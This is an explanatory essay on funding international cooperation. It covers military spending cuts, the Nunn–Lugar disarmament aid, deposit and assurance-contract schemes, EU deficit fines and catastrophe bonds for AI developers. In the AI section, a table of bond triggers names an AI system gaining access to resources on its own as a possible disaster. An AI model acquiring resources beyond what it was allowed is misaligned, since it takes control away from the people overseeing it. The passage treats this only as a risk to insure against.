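### A 2 percent cut and a fossil fuel treaty

More than 50 Nobel laureates revived the idea in December 2021 by calling on every country to cut military spending by 2 percent a year. The physicist Carlo Rovelli and Matteo Smerlak explain the plan in Scientific American's *A Small Cut in World Military Spending*. Each country arms because its rivals do, so all spend more and none becomes safer. If they all cut together, the balance of power stays the same. Rovelli and Smerlak estimate the savings at more than $1 trillion over five years. Half would go to a global fund for pandemics, climate change and extreme poverty, and governments would keep the rest.

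The plan's proponents say it would cost states nothing, which is true only in comparison with budgets that would otherwise have grown. If world military spending started at $2 trillion and would have risen by 2.6 percent a year, as it did in 2020, the plan would save about $1.4 trillion over five years. Only $580 billion of that would be a cut below the starting level, and the rest would be forgone growth. If the fund received half of the $1.4 trillion, governments would pay it about $110 billion more than they had cut from the starting level.

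A country that made the cuts alone would also fall behind quickly. After five years its budget would be almost 10 percent smaller, while a rival whose spending grew by 5.9 percent a year, as Russia's did in 2025, would have increased its own by a third. The laureates therefore asked for negotiations, but Russia invaded Ukraine about two months later. Four cuts of 2 percent would have brought world spending down from $2 trillion to about $1.84 trillion by 2025, more than $1 trillion below the actual figure.

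In *The Double Dividend*, Geyer and Riccoboni (2026) propose a fund intended to work without every country's agreement. It would be part of a Fossil Fuel Treaty, a planned agreement to stop expanding coal, oil and gas production and then phase it out. Members would contribute an agreed percentage of their military budgets, and levies on fossil fuels would provide further money. The fund would help countries that depend on fossil fuels replace the lost income, and would protect workers. Access might be limited to countries that ratified the treaty and so promised to end new production projects.

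Geyer and Riccoboni do not specify the percentage. They cite campaigns for cuts of 5 percent a year for ten years and for a single cut of 10 percent, as well as Mexico's 2024 proposal to spend 1 percent of military budgets on planting forests. Eighteen governments had joined the initiative by April 2026. Most are small island states, and none is among the 15 biggest military spenders, which account for 80 percent of the world total.

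Colombia and Pakistan have by far the largest military budgets in the group, at $14.5 billion and $11.9 billion. Together they would pay $264 million a year at 1 percent of their budgets, while the shortfall that Geyer and Riccoboni want to close is in the trillions. Pakistan, which fought India in May 2025, raised its military spending by 11 percent that year.

Geyer and Riccoboni reply that treaties can work without the most powerful countries, citing the landmine ban. A ban can bring shame on countries that never signed it, and every member that complies destroys some mines. But a fund can spend only what its members pay in, so the absence of the richest countries harms it much more.

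### How the Pentagon paid for Soviet disarmament

When the Soviet Union collapsed, it had about 30,000 nuclear warheads, 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and tens of thousands of weapons scientists who "didn't know how to feed their families", as NTI's *The Nunn-Lugar Vision* (2012) puts it. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus now had the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals in the world, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *With Courage and Persistence*. US senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, feared that somebody would steal or sell a weapon. In late 1991 Congress passed their law, which let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its existing budget on securing and destroying Soviet weapons.

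For the first two years the Pentagon had to take the money from its other programmes, and it spent little. Congress then appropriated money specifically for the work, usually $300 million to a little over $500 million a year. In the mid-1990s this was about 0.15 percent of American military spending.

Russia received most of the help as equipment and services instead of cash. A 1992 umbrella agreement exempted the aid from Russian taxes, protected American contractors from liability and let US officials examine the equipment and records. The Pentagon then made a separate agreement with a Russian ministry for each type of work, such as destroying missile silos. It hired contractors, often large American engineering companies, which supplied cranes and cutting tools or paid Russian firms to do the job. Under many later contracts, a Russian firm earned a fixed price for each step once American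 staff confirmed it was complete.

Pentagon teams visited sites to check that the Russians were using the equipment as agreed, although Congress's auditors complained in the mid-1990s that these visits had started slowly. The START arms treaty also let the United States send inspectors and use satellites to watch Russia destroy launchers.

Some expensive failures happened despite these checks. The Pentagon spent about $95 million on a plant in Siberia to destroy liquid missile fuel, then learned in 2002 that Russia had already used the fuel to launch rockets into space. The agreement had not required Russia to deliver fuel to the plant. Afterwards the Pentagon demanded firmer commitments before it built anything.

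### What the programme removed

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives totals up to 31 May 2013. It was the last scorecard before Russia left the original agreement, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduces it.

| Item | Stock around 1994 | Removed by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
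| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Launchers on submarines | 728 | 492 | 612 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |

The warhead total is the least certain of these figures. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency says the programme deactivated "up to" 7,616 warheads by destroying their missiles. A deactivated warhead no longer has its missile, but it may still be in storage. The destruction of silos and submarines is easier to verify because it is visible by satellite.

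Russia would have removed some of the weapons without the aid, because START required it to reduce its launchers and many of its missiles were near the end of their working lives. The aid probably made the biggest difference to how soon Russia removed the weapons and how well it guarded the warheads in the meantime. The programme improved security at 24 storage sites and paid for more than 600 shipments of warheads to safer places.

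Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all their nuclear weapons by the end of 1996. Money was only part of the reason. Ukraine also received reactor fuel and a promise from Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014. The bargain reduced the risk of nuclear theft, but many Ukrainians now think it made their country less safe.

The programme also tried to keep weapons scientists from selling their skills. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia opened a science centre in Moscow in 1994, and a similar one followed in Kyiv. The centres gave the scientists grants for civilian projects. The agency says its efforts provided civilian work for more than 22,000 of them.

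That number shows how many scientists received work, but not how many would otherwise have helped another country build weapons. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber reported in 2005 that about a fifth of the 602 Russian scientists they surveyed would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those with Western grants were less willing, which suggests that the money helped, although scientists who sought such grants may already have been friendlier to the West. In 2007 Congress's auditors examined a related programme at the US Energy Department and found that more than half of the people paid through the projects they checked claimed no weapons experience.

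In October 2012 Russia announced it would not extend the umbrella agreement, which expired the following June. Russian officials said their country could now pay for the work itself, and they disliked the terms on liability and access to secret sites. A narrower agreement kept some nuclear security projects going but left out the destruction of missiles and chemical weapons. At the end of 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea, Russia refused most of the remaining help. It also withdrew from the Moscow science centre, which moved to Kazakhstan.

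By then the programme had deactivated most of the warheads it could. The Carnegie Endowment reported 6,760 deactivated by August 2005, or 89 percent of the 2013 total. A 2010 scorecard in *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* lists 7,599, only 17 fewer than in 2013.

### Warhead uranium as reactor fuel

Under a separate deal in 1993, Russia agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads, over 20 years. Russian plants diluted each tonne into about 29 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which can fuel a power station but not a bomb. USEC, a company the US government owned until 1998, bought the diluted uranium and resold it to electricity companies. American monitors visited the Russian plants, where instruments measured the uranium as it flowed through the pipes.

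The last shipment arrived in December 2013. By then Russia had earned about $17 billion, or roughly $850,000 per warhead, and for much of the period the fuel had produced about a tenth of American electricity. The purchase needed little public money because power companies had to buy fuel anyway. Russia would have lost a customer if it had stopped diluting warhead uranium.

The market also caused problems. The two sides argued over prices, and Russia held back deliveries in the late 1990s until Congress provided $325 million to buy some of the natural uranium involved. USEC had a reason to pay as little as possible, even if that put the disarmament deal at risk. American companies also came to depend on Russian fuel, and were still buying about a quarter of their enriched uranium from Russia when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

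A similar plan for plutonium shows how much the uranium deal depended on having a product that could sell without a subsidy. In 2000 the two countries each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium, much of it as reactor fuel. But plutonium fuel costs more to make than ordinary uranium fuel, so it needed a subsidy. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016, and in 2018 the United States abandoned a plant on which it had spent billions of dollars.

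### The objection that aid freed Russian money for arms

Critics of Nunn–Lugar argued from the start that every dollar of American aid let Russia spend another dollar on new weapons. In 1996 Rich Kelly of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the programme a "wasteful and dangerous illusion". Russia did keep building missiles and began deploying a new type, the Topol-M, in the late 1990s.

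This is the same fungibility problem as with health aid, and here too the aid could free only money that Russia would otherwise have spent on the same work. In the 1990s Russia often failed to pay its own soldiers, so it would probably not have spent much on cutting up old submarines. The objection became stronger after 2000, as rising oil prices increased the Russian government's revenue.

Congress had tried to limit the danger in the 1991 law. Before a country could receive aid, the President had to certify that the country was committed to investing its own money in dismantling weapons, forgoing excessive military modernisation and not reusing uranium or plutonium from old warheads in new ones. But the word "excessive" left the President wide discretion. Congress later set a clearer test for a chemical weapons destruction plant, requiring Russia to commit at least $25 million a year of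 its own money.

The uranium money is harder to defend on this point. It came to about twice what Congress provided for the Pentagon programme over two decades, and it went to the Russian atomic energy authorities, who also built warheads. Russia gave up valuable uranium in return, but it had far more than its weapons needed. The purchase may therefore have helped to pay for the nuclear weapons Russia kept, while removing material that thieves could have used to make others. The United States feared theft more than a Russian attack in the 1990s, so this was a reasonable trade.

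### Why these deals worked when common funds did not

In the five-country game, each country loses by spending alone, but the United States expected to gain from Nunn–Lugar even if nobody else paid. If a stolen warhead would do $1 trillion of damage to an American city, spending $400 million a year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by at least 1 in 2,500. Other countries could free ride on that protection without weakening the American motive to provide it. A development fund offered its donors much less direct protection, and Congress could see Nunn–Lugar as defence spending but never saw foreign aid that way.

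The results were also easy to explain to Congress each year. Lugar could announce how many silos and submarines the programme had removed, whereas the UN spent decades trying to define a military budget. But a number that is easy to collect can still be a poor measure of safety, as the count of scientists shows.

For both deals, the United States needed agreement from only a few governments rather than a worldwide vote, and it could start with one silo while still negotiating over the next. The plutonium agreement had the same advantage, a motivated donor, and material that inspectors could weigh, but it still failed. Russia's poverty in the 1990s probably mattered as much as the design, because it made American money worth the intrusion, and Russia refused once it could manage without the money.

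Russia's departure from Nunn–Lugar did less damage than leaving a common fund would. When a country leaves a fund, it stops paying, and programmes that depend on the money may close. By the time Russia left Nunn–Lugar, the submarines had been scrapped and American reactors had burned most of the uranium. Russia could build new weapons, but it would have to pay for them again.

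## Refundable deposits and assurance contracts

Canada could leave the Kyoto Protocol without paying for its excess emissions because nobody held any of its money. With a refundable deposit, a country pays the penalty in advance and gets the money back if it keeps its promise. Gerber and Wichardt (2007) propose such a scheme for treaties in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*.

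Each country first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If all of them pay, each then decides whether to contribute to the public good, and the institution refunds those that contribute their agreed share. If any country doesn't pay, the institution refunds the others, and the countries are free to contribute or not, as before.

### How large the deposit must be

In the five-country game, a country that spends $10 billion on safety gets back $4 billion, so it saves $6 billion by keeping its money. The deposit has to exceed that saving, which is (*a* − *b*)*c* in Gerber and Wichardt's notation, where *c* is the agreed contribution, *a* is what each unit costs the contributor and *b* is what the contributor gets back from it. Here that is (1 − 0.4) × 10, or 6. The table shows the results, in billions of dollars, once all five countries have paid a deposit of 7.

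| Other countries that contribute | Contribute and recover the deposit | Keep the 10 and lose the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −7 |
| 1 | −2 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 |

Contributing is now better by 1 in every row. Once all five countries have paid the deposit, each can therefore expect all five to contribute, which gives it a gain of 10. If a country refuses to pay, the scheme collapses and it gets 0. Paying carries no risk, because a country gets its deposit straight back if another refuses.

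But universal refusal can also be stable. If two countries refuse, a third can't make the scheme go ahead by paying, so it has no reason to pay. Even a small handling fee would give it a reason not to, because if the institution kept 1 percent of every deposit, a country that paid while the others refused would lose $70 million for nothing.

Countries also need enough cash to cover both the deposit and the contribution, a total of 17 in this case. Gerber and Wichardt suggest splitting a large project into steps. Ten yearly contributions of 1 would each require a deposit of just over 0.6, which the institution could return and collect again every year. But any country could then end the scheme at the start of any year by not paying the deposit again.

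Deposits can also solve a problem with agreements that have a known end date. In the last year of a three-year agreement, no country has any future cooperation to lose, so each keeps its money. Since every country expects this, none has a reason to contribute in the second year either, or in the first. In *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026), players can pay deposits during the game and recover them at the end. In the five-country game, a deposit of 7 paid after the second year would secure the third year's contributions. The prospect of gaining 10 in the third year would then be enough to secure contributions in the first two.

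Paying late is also cheaper because the country waits less time for its refund. If a country values money next year at 0.9 of money now, waiting one year for a refund of 7 costs it 0.7, while waiting two years costs 1.33. Salizzoni and colleagues point out that countries don't have to commit to anything in advance, but the institution does. It must keep to its refund rule and still have the money at the end.

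### When one country stays out

Gerber and Wichardt's scheme depends on the threat that all countries will abandon it if one refuses to join. In *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler (2021) find this threat implausible, because the remaining countries would do better to go ahead without the one that refused. They cite the Paris climate agreement, which almost all other members stood by after the United States announced that it would withdraw.

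The five-country game supports them. If four countries contribute without the fifth, each of the four gains 6 instead of 0, and the outsider gains 16. A country that expects the others to carry on will therefore refuse to join, since joining would gain it only 10. The same reasoning applies to the next country. Three contributors gain 2 each, but two would lose 2 each, so three is the smallest group that can gain by going ahead. Each of those three knows that the scheme would fail without it. Without a believable all-or-nothing rule, the deposit scheme could shrink from five members to three, with each member gaining 2 and each outsider gaining 12.

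Computer programs might make the threat more believable. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) describes players who each put money in escrow, held by a third party or a program, and use a program to set how much is released. Suppose each of four countries sets its program to match the average of the other countries' contributions, rounded down to a whole billion. If the fifth contributes nothing, the four programs would lower their payments from 10 to 7, then to 5, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. The fifth country gains nothing by free riding, and no government has to decide in anger to stop paying. But the four governments could still switch to programs that ignore the fifth, and each would be 6 better off.

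### A refunding club for the climate

Gersbach, whose incentive contracts for politicians came up earlier, and Ralph Winkler have worked on deposits that don't require everyone to join. In the version with Hummel, members of a climate club pay an initial fee into a fund, which invests the money. Each year the fund distributes part of its assets to members in proportion to their emissions cuts, adjusted by a weight for each country. Members choose their own policies and have no fixed target.

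Suppose that cutting one more tonne would cost a country $50 and spare it $10 of climate damage. The country would make the cut only if doing so raised its refund by more than $40. A country that cuts slightly less gets a slightly smaller refund, so it always has a reason to cut more, unlike Chile once its bond target is out of reach. A country that leaves loses all its future refunds.

Refunds give members a reason to follow the plan but not to join it. Gersbach and colleagues ask how ambitious the plan can be before a region prefers to stay out. In their model of twelve world regions, all twelve take part if the plan takes into account about 27 percent of the damage that members do to one another. Warming would then reach about 2.4°C, compared with 3.1°C without cooperation and 1.7–1.8°C under the best joint plan. These results are probably too optimistic because the model treats Africa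 and Latin America as single countries, and dozens of separate governments would have more reason to free ride.

The club would need $2.64 trillion at the start. Gersbach and colleagues put that at 0.326 percent of world GDP in 2015, but their yearly figures imply a world GDP of about $81 trillion, so the share is 3.3 percent. Their percentage matches ten years of output. Every region would also have to pay the most it was willing to pay. Africa, for example, would pay up to $223 billion for refunds worth $115 billion, because it suffers so much from climate change that it would gain overall.

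Members could pay in instalments, but each instalment would give them a new chance to drop out. They could also borrow the fee from the fund, but then a country that stopped cutting emissions could default on its loan and lose little of its own money. Gersbach and colleagues prefer that countries borrow from ordinary lenders, although this would be expensive for governments already deep in debt. *International emission permit markets with refunding* (Gersbach and Winkler, 2011) avoids the upfront payment by pooling the revenue from auctions of emission permits and returning it to countries in fixed shares. A country with a tenth of the pool would keep only a tenth of the revenue from each extra permit it sold, so it would issue fewer.

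To get beyond the modest version, Gersbach and colleagues suggest that ten to twenty of the largest emitters agree to start only if all of them take part. This relies on the threat they had called unbelievable, that the others will not go ahead if one country stays out. The threat is more plausible in a small group of large emitters, because losing China or the United States could make the effort pointless for the others.

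### A bonus for signing when others don't

A deposit can make countries contribute once they have all signed, but each may still refuse to sign because it expects the others to refuse. The economist Alexander Tabarrok designed a contract to overcome that expectation. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) starts with a village that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A villager who works on it while others stay at home wastes the effort. The mayor can prevent this with an assurance contract, under which work begins only if enough people sign up. Crowdfunding sites use the same rule when they collect pledges only if the total reaches a target.

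If the mayor needs only some of the villagers, each still hopes the others will do the work. If the mayor requires all of them, nobody can free ride, but anyone who expects a neighbour to refuse has no reason to sign. Tabarrok therefore adds a bonus, paid to those who sign if too few others do. This is called a dominant assurance contract because signing is the best choice whatever the others do.

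Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives a simple example from Tabarrok. Ten people would each get $100 of benefit from a project that costs $800, so the organiser asks each for $80. The organiser also promises a $5 bonus to everyone who pledges if fewer than ten people do.

| | All nine others pledge | Somebody else refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Pay $80, gain $20 overall | Pay nothing, receive $5 |
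| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

All ten pledge, the project goes ahead, and the organiser never has to pay the bonus. Sinn's PRIZE tokens are partly based on this idea, but their payout doesn't depend on how many people join.

The contract is weaker if it can succeed without everyone. If the organiser needed only nine people at about $89 each, those nine would gain about $11 each and the tenth would gain $100 without paying, so everybody would want to be the tenth. The contract also works less well when the organiser doesn't know how much people value the project. In one of Tabarrok's examples, people's valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. The most profitable contract requires about half of them to sign, and it succeeds only about half the time, even if the project costs nothing to produce.

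The 2023 LessWrong post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* concludes that these contracts can't raise much money in most realistic conditions, because an organiser can rarely identify many people who all value the good above some minimum. Governments are fewer and easier to study than contributors to a crowdfunding campaign, but they too have a reason to understate what they would gain.

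Tabarrok's bonus and Gerber and Wichardt's deposit could work together. Suppose a foundation promised five countries that if any of them refused to pay the deposit, it would give $100 million to each country that had paid. A country that paid would gain $10 billion if all paid and $100 million if they didn't, while a country that refused would get nothing. The bonus removes the reason for all five to refuse, and the deposit then makes them contribute. The foundation would risk at most $400 million. But a country could still refuse in the hope that the other four would go ahead without it, because the $100 million bonus is far smaller than the possible gain of $16 billion.

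### Selling the right to collect the penalty

A government might hesitate to risk $7 billion on an honest promise that a recession could force it to break. Abramowicz and Ayres (2010), in *Compensating Commitments*, suggest that it sell an investor the right to collect the penalty if the promise is broken. Their example is a dieter who has a 10 percent chance of losing thirty pounds without a penalty and a 40 percent chance with $10,000 at stake. An investor should pay almost $6,000 for the 60 percent chance of collecting that $10,000. The dieter keeps the $6,000 either way but still loses $10,000 by failing, so the incentive is as strong as before and costs much less.

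Each country in the five-country game could likewise sell investors the right to receive $7 billion if it kept its money. If investors saw a 10 percent chance of that, they would pay about $700 million. Abramowicz and Ayres's main example for governments is a bond that pays holders a dollar for every dollar of budget deficit. They also imagine countries selling similar bonds to back a trade agreement. Bondholders would then bring complaints before a neutral tribunal, which might cause less friction than complaints from the injured country.

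Bondholders would profit if the government broke its promise, however, so they would have a reason to lobby for that. Abramowicz and Ayres propose limiting each holder to 2 percent of the bonds, so that holders free ride on each other's lobbying, or cancelling the bonds of anyone who lobbies. The government could also be tempted to sell the bonds shortly before an election, spend the proceeds and leave its successor to keep the promise or pay.

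The successor might try to cancel the debt. In 1934 the US Supreme Court held that Congress could not simply cancel the government's obligations under war insurance policies, but did not decide whether Congress could withdraw the right to sue for payment. Abramowicz and Ayres note that a government could reassure buyers by placing assets in escrow in another country, but they doubt that the United States would do it.

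The price of such a bond is also hard to interpret. In 2008 James Hurman, a New Zealander, auctioned a promise to pay NZ$1,000 for every cigarette he smoked from then on. The winning bid was only NZ$300. Bidders may have been sure that Hurman would quit, or they may have doubted that they could make him pay. A low price for a government's bond would be ambiguous in the same way.

### Deposits and bonuses in the laboratory

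Experiments support the theory when an agreement requires everyone to join. Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, had people decide whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before they chose their contributions. Groups achieved nearly the highest possible joint payoff when all members had to join. The deposits worked much less well, and sometimes did harm, when an agreement could start with only some of the group, which is the situation Gersbach and colleagues expect in practice.

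Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, found that deposits too small to deter cheating still helped players coordinate, and that the agreements remained highly effective when players were unsure how much the public good would be worth. Small deposits may work by showing players that the others intend to contribute. If so, governments could start with deposits well below 6, though players who are reassured but not deterred can still be tempted to cheat later.

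Bracht and Feltovich (2007) tested deposits between two people. An investor could hand money to a partner, who could share the proceeds or keep them all. The partner first put a sum in escrow and would lose it by keeping everything. When partners chose a large enough sum, the pairs reached efficient outcomes. Investors also trusted partners who had put up less, but they invested less with them, and their trust declined over time.

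In experiments by McEvoy and co-authors (2008), groups provided less of the public good when members could break their commitments and had to finance enforcement themselves, partly because many did break them. Provision rose considerably when an agreement required everyone to join.

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) reports the most detailed tests of Tabarrok's bonus. Groups of ten had two minutes to pledge a total of 300 experimental dollars to a project. Each member privately learned what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100, so a typical project was worth 600 to the group. In some campaigns, members who pledged during the first minute would get a bonus of 20 percent of their pledge if the campaign failed. These bonuses raised the success rate to more than 1.5 times what it was without them.

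People kept contributing in the second minute, when pledges no longer earned a bonus. Offering bonuses on both early and late pledges also raised the success rate, but it caused a rush at the end in which some campaigns narrowly failed and the organiser had to pay the bonuses. A 10 percent bonus worked less well than a 20 percent one.

A newer experiment studied owners who hold out for a better deal when a buyer needs several properties at once. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports that by the second half of the sessions, owners agreed to 35 percent more sales with a bonus, and the buyer got enough properties nearly twice as often. Tabarrok, who writes for that blog and took part in both studies, says in its *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the bonuses "work". They raise success rates, but many campaigns still fail, which wouldn't happen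 if pledging were always the best choice.

In all these experiments, the organisers held the money, saw every contribution and applied the rules impartially. Governments that have tried to penalise one another have had no neutral party to do this.

### The European Union's unused penalties

Countries that share a currency can free ride on each other's careful budgets, since a government that borrows too much may raise interest rates for the others or need a rescue. The European Union's Maastricht Treaty of 1992 therefore limited yearly deficits to 3 percent of GDP and debt to 60 percent. It also let the Council, in which national ministers vote, demand deposits or fines from euro countries that persistently break the rules.

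Under rules adopted in 1997, a country would deposit 0.2 percent of its GDP plus a tenth of the amount by which its deficit exceeded 3 percent of GDP, up to a total of 0.5 percent of GDP a year. A country with a deficit of 5 percent would deposit 0.4 percent. The Union would pay no interest and would normally turn the deposit into a fine if the country had not corrected its deficit within two years.

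Unlike Gerber and Wichardt's deposit, the one in the EU's 1997 deficit rules came due only after a country had broken the rules, so ministers would have had to demand cash from a government that was already short of it. In November 2003 France and Germany were both over the deficit limit. Ministers voted to suspend the procedure against them, even though Germany had originally pressed for the penalties and the rules would have shared any fines among the countries that had kept their deficits down. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the vote in 2004, but the two countries never paid a deposit, and governments loosened the rules a year later.

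After the euro debt crisis, the European Union tried to make penalties harder to block. Under rules adopted in 2011, a penalty recommended by the European Commission, the Union's executive, takes effect unless a large majority of ministers votes against it within ten days. The main test was Spain and Portugal, which both missed their deficit targets in 2015. Spain's deficit was 5.1 percent of GDP against a target of 4.2 percent, and Portugal's was 4.4 percent against a target of below 3 percent. In July 2016 ministers agreed that neither country had taken effective action to reduce its deficit. Each then faced a fine of up to 0.2 percent of GDP, or about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal.

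The Commission recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal, citing their reforms and difficult economic conditions, and ministers agreed in August. The new voting rule made no difference because it protected only penalties the Commission was willing to propose. A few weeks before the decision, Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker had explained the Commission's lenience toward France's deficit by saying "because it is France".

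Both countries brought their deficits below 3 percent by their new deadlines, helped by economic growth, so the rules may have influenced them even though neither was fined. The Union has fined governments for misreporting. Spain paid about €19 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending, and Austria paid a fine in 2018 over false figures from Salzburg. Those penalties were small, and a false statistic is easier to prove than a lack of effort.

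When the Union reformed its rules in 2024, no country had ever paid a fine for its deficit. Governments now agree on a spending path for several years. A fine can be at most 0.05 percent of GDP every six months until ministers accept that the country has acted. Based on Spain's 2015 GDP, that would be about €540 million each time, and the total would take two years to reach the old maximum. Ministers may find a smaller fine easier to impose, but a government can also ignore it more easily. Ministers still make the decision, and their own governments may need leniency one day.

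### Who holds the money and who declares a default

If countries pay a deposit in advance, the holder doesn't have to collect money from a government that doesn't want to pay, which is the hardest part of the European procedure. Gerber and Wichardt propose that an independent institution, such as the World Bank, hold the deposits. It would only have to resist demands for a refund. It could also require each country to prove that it had contributed, and a country without evidence would lose its deposit by default.

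That would penalize honest countries with poor records. If the institution wrongly rejected one honest claim in ten, each contributing country would lose an average of $700 million on a $7 billion deposit. The smallest deposit that deters cheating would also rise, from just over $6 billion to about $6.7 billion, because honest countries would no longer be sure of a refund.

The World Bank also answers to its member governments, and the United States has the most votes. If those governments had to decide whether a large shareholder had defaulted, they could find reasons to be lenient, as European ministers did. Investors who had bought Abramowicz and Ayres's bonds would instead press a tribunal to find a default, so it would have to guard against false accusations.

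The cost of tying up money also differs between countries. If the institution paid 4 percent interest on deposits, a government that borrowed at 4 percent would lose nothing, while a poorer one that borrowed at 10 percent would lose $420 million a year on a $7 billion deposit. Paying higher interest on poor countries' deposits could correct this, but somebody would have to fund the extra interest.

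Powerful states have other reasons to refuse. They can expect the rest to want an agreement even without them, and they are used to making promises without posting collateral. They may also distrust whoever holds the money. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Many people considered the freeze justified, but a government that fears similar treatment will hesitate to deposit billions with an institution its rivals can influence.

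In the United States, Congress would have to appropriate the deposit before the country received anything in return. But it would need to do so only once, and later Congresses would know that refusing the yearly contribution meant losing money the country had already paid.

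## Catastrophe bonds for AI developers

A country that posts a deposit can lose no more than that deposit. Liability law has a similar limit, because a court can order an AI developer to pay for any amount of damage but can't collect more than the developer owns. With a catastrophe bond, outside investors would put up money for victims in advance, and the developer would pay more for this coverage if its safety practices were poor.

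### Damage larger than a company can pay

Suppose a developer has assets of $5 billion and a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that does $50 billion of damage. It could halve that chance by spending $100 million a year on safety. This would prevent an average of $250 million of damage a year, so the spending is worthwhile for society. But the company can lose only its $5 billion, so the spending would save it an average of just $25 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend the money.

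Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains how compulsory insurance can help. An insurer covering the full $50 billion would have to charge at least $500 million a year, or $250 million after the safety work. If the insurer could see the work and lowered the premium, the company would save $250 million by spending $100 million. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company gains little from covering damages it could never pay itself.

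No insurer offers $50 billion of cover. Trout estimates that a company can buy about $20 billion at most. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a sudden bill of that size without going bankrupt, while smaller firms such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic had few assets they could sell quickly, but they might have been able to raise the money from investors, and both have become much more valuable since.

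Trout therefore concludes that limited assets are not the industry's main problem. Developers are racing for market share, and when one pays for safety research, its rivals get much of the benefit. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) gives limited assets more weight. It lists them among the three main causes of underinvestment in safety, along with the race and the slow pace of regulation.

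Both arguments depend on courts holding developers liable. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the law doesn't focus on making developers pay for harm.

### Reti and Weil's design

In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose a catastrophe bond for AI disasters. It would work like a hurricane bond, with the AI developer in the insurer's place. A separate company would hold the investors' money, and some or all of it would go toward the damage if a defined AI disaster occurred.

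The developer would pay for its own protection, unlike the countries that the pandemic bonds covered. Its coupon would have a base rate plus a surcharge for poor safety. The surcharge would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's practices that would work much like a credit rating. Nobody has built it yet. Reti and Weil expect an industry body could assemble the index from the methods of organisations that already test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. Developers would have to publish risk data and admit outside auditors.

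The contract also has to define a disaster, and Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | When investors lose money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Court award | A court orders the developer to pay damages | Victims may wait for years |
| Measured event | For example, an AI system gains access to more than a set amount of resources on its own | The event may be a poor guide to the damage |
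| Industry losses | Losses from AI across the whole industry pass a set total | Careful developers share the cost of a careless one |

They suggest combining the first two, so that a measured event would move the money into escrow and a court ruling would release it. This protects investors from paying for a harmless event, but victims still have to wait for the court.

A developer could leave the scheme by not selling a new bond when the old one matured. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could prevent this by licensing only developers that hold a minimum amount of cover.

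### What $50 million a year would buy

Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year to AI disasters. Investors would also want a reward for taking the risk, which Reti and Weil set at four to six times the expected loss. Past catastrophe bonds have had multiples of roughly two to five, and higher ones for unfamiliar risks. The coupon is therefore between 10% (2% + 4 × 2%) and 14% (2% + 6 × 2%).

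If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support $500 million of cover at a 10 percent coupon, or $357 million at 14 percent. Both amounts depend heavily on the 2 percent expected loss, which is a guess. The table applies the same multiples to other expected losses.

| Expected yearly loss | Coupon | Cover for $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5–7% | $714 million to $1 billion |
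| 2% | 10–14% | $357 million to $500 million |
| 5% | 25–35% | $143 million to $200 million |

Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, so $500 million would have paid for 0.4 percent of it. Reti and Weil call their estimate a floor and think the market could grow within years to between $3 billion and $5 billion, which is at most 4 percent of Katrina's damage.

The cover is also expensive. Developers would pay $50 million a year for $500 million of cover, against an expected annual loss of $10 million. A rich company could set aside its own money instead. Suppose it put $100 million into an account that earned 4 percent, when it could have earned 10 percent elsewhere. It would give up $6 million a year in earnings and lose an average of $2 million a year to accidents. The total of $8 million is less than the $10 million to $14 million it would pay investors for the same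 cover, and the company would have more reason to be careful because its own money would be at stake. The bond makes more sense for a start-up that can't spare $100 million.

### Bonds whose issuers write the triggers

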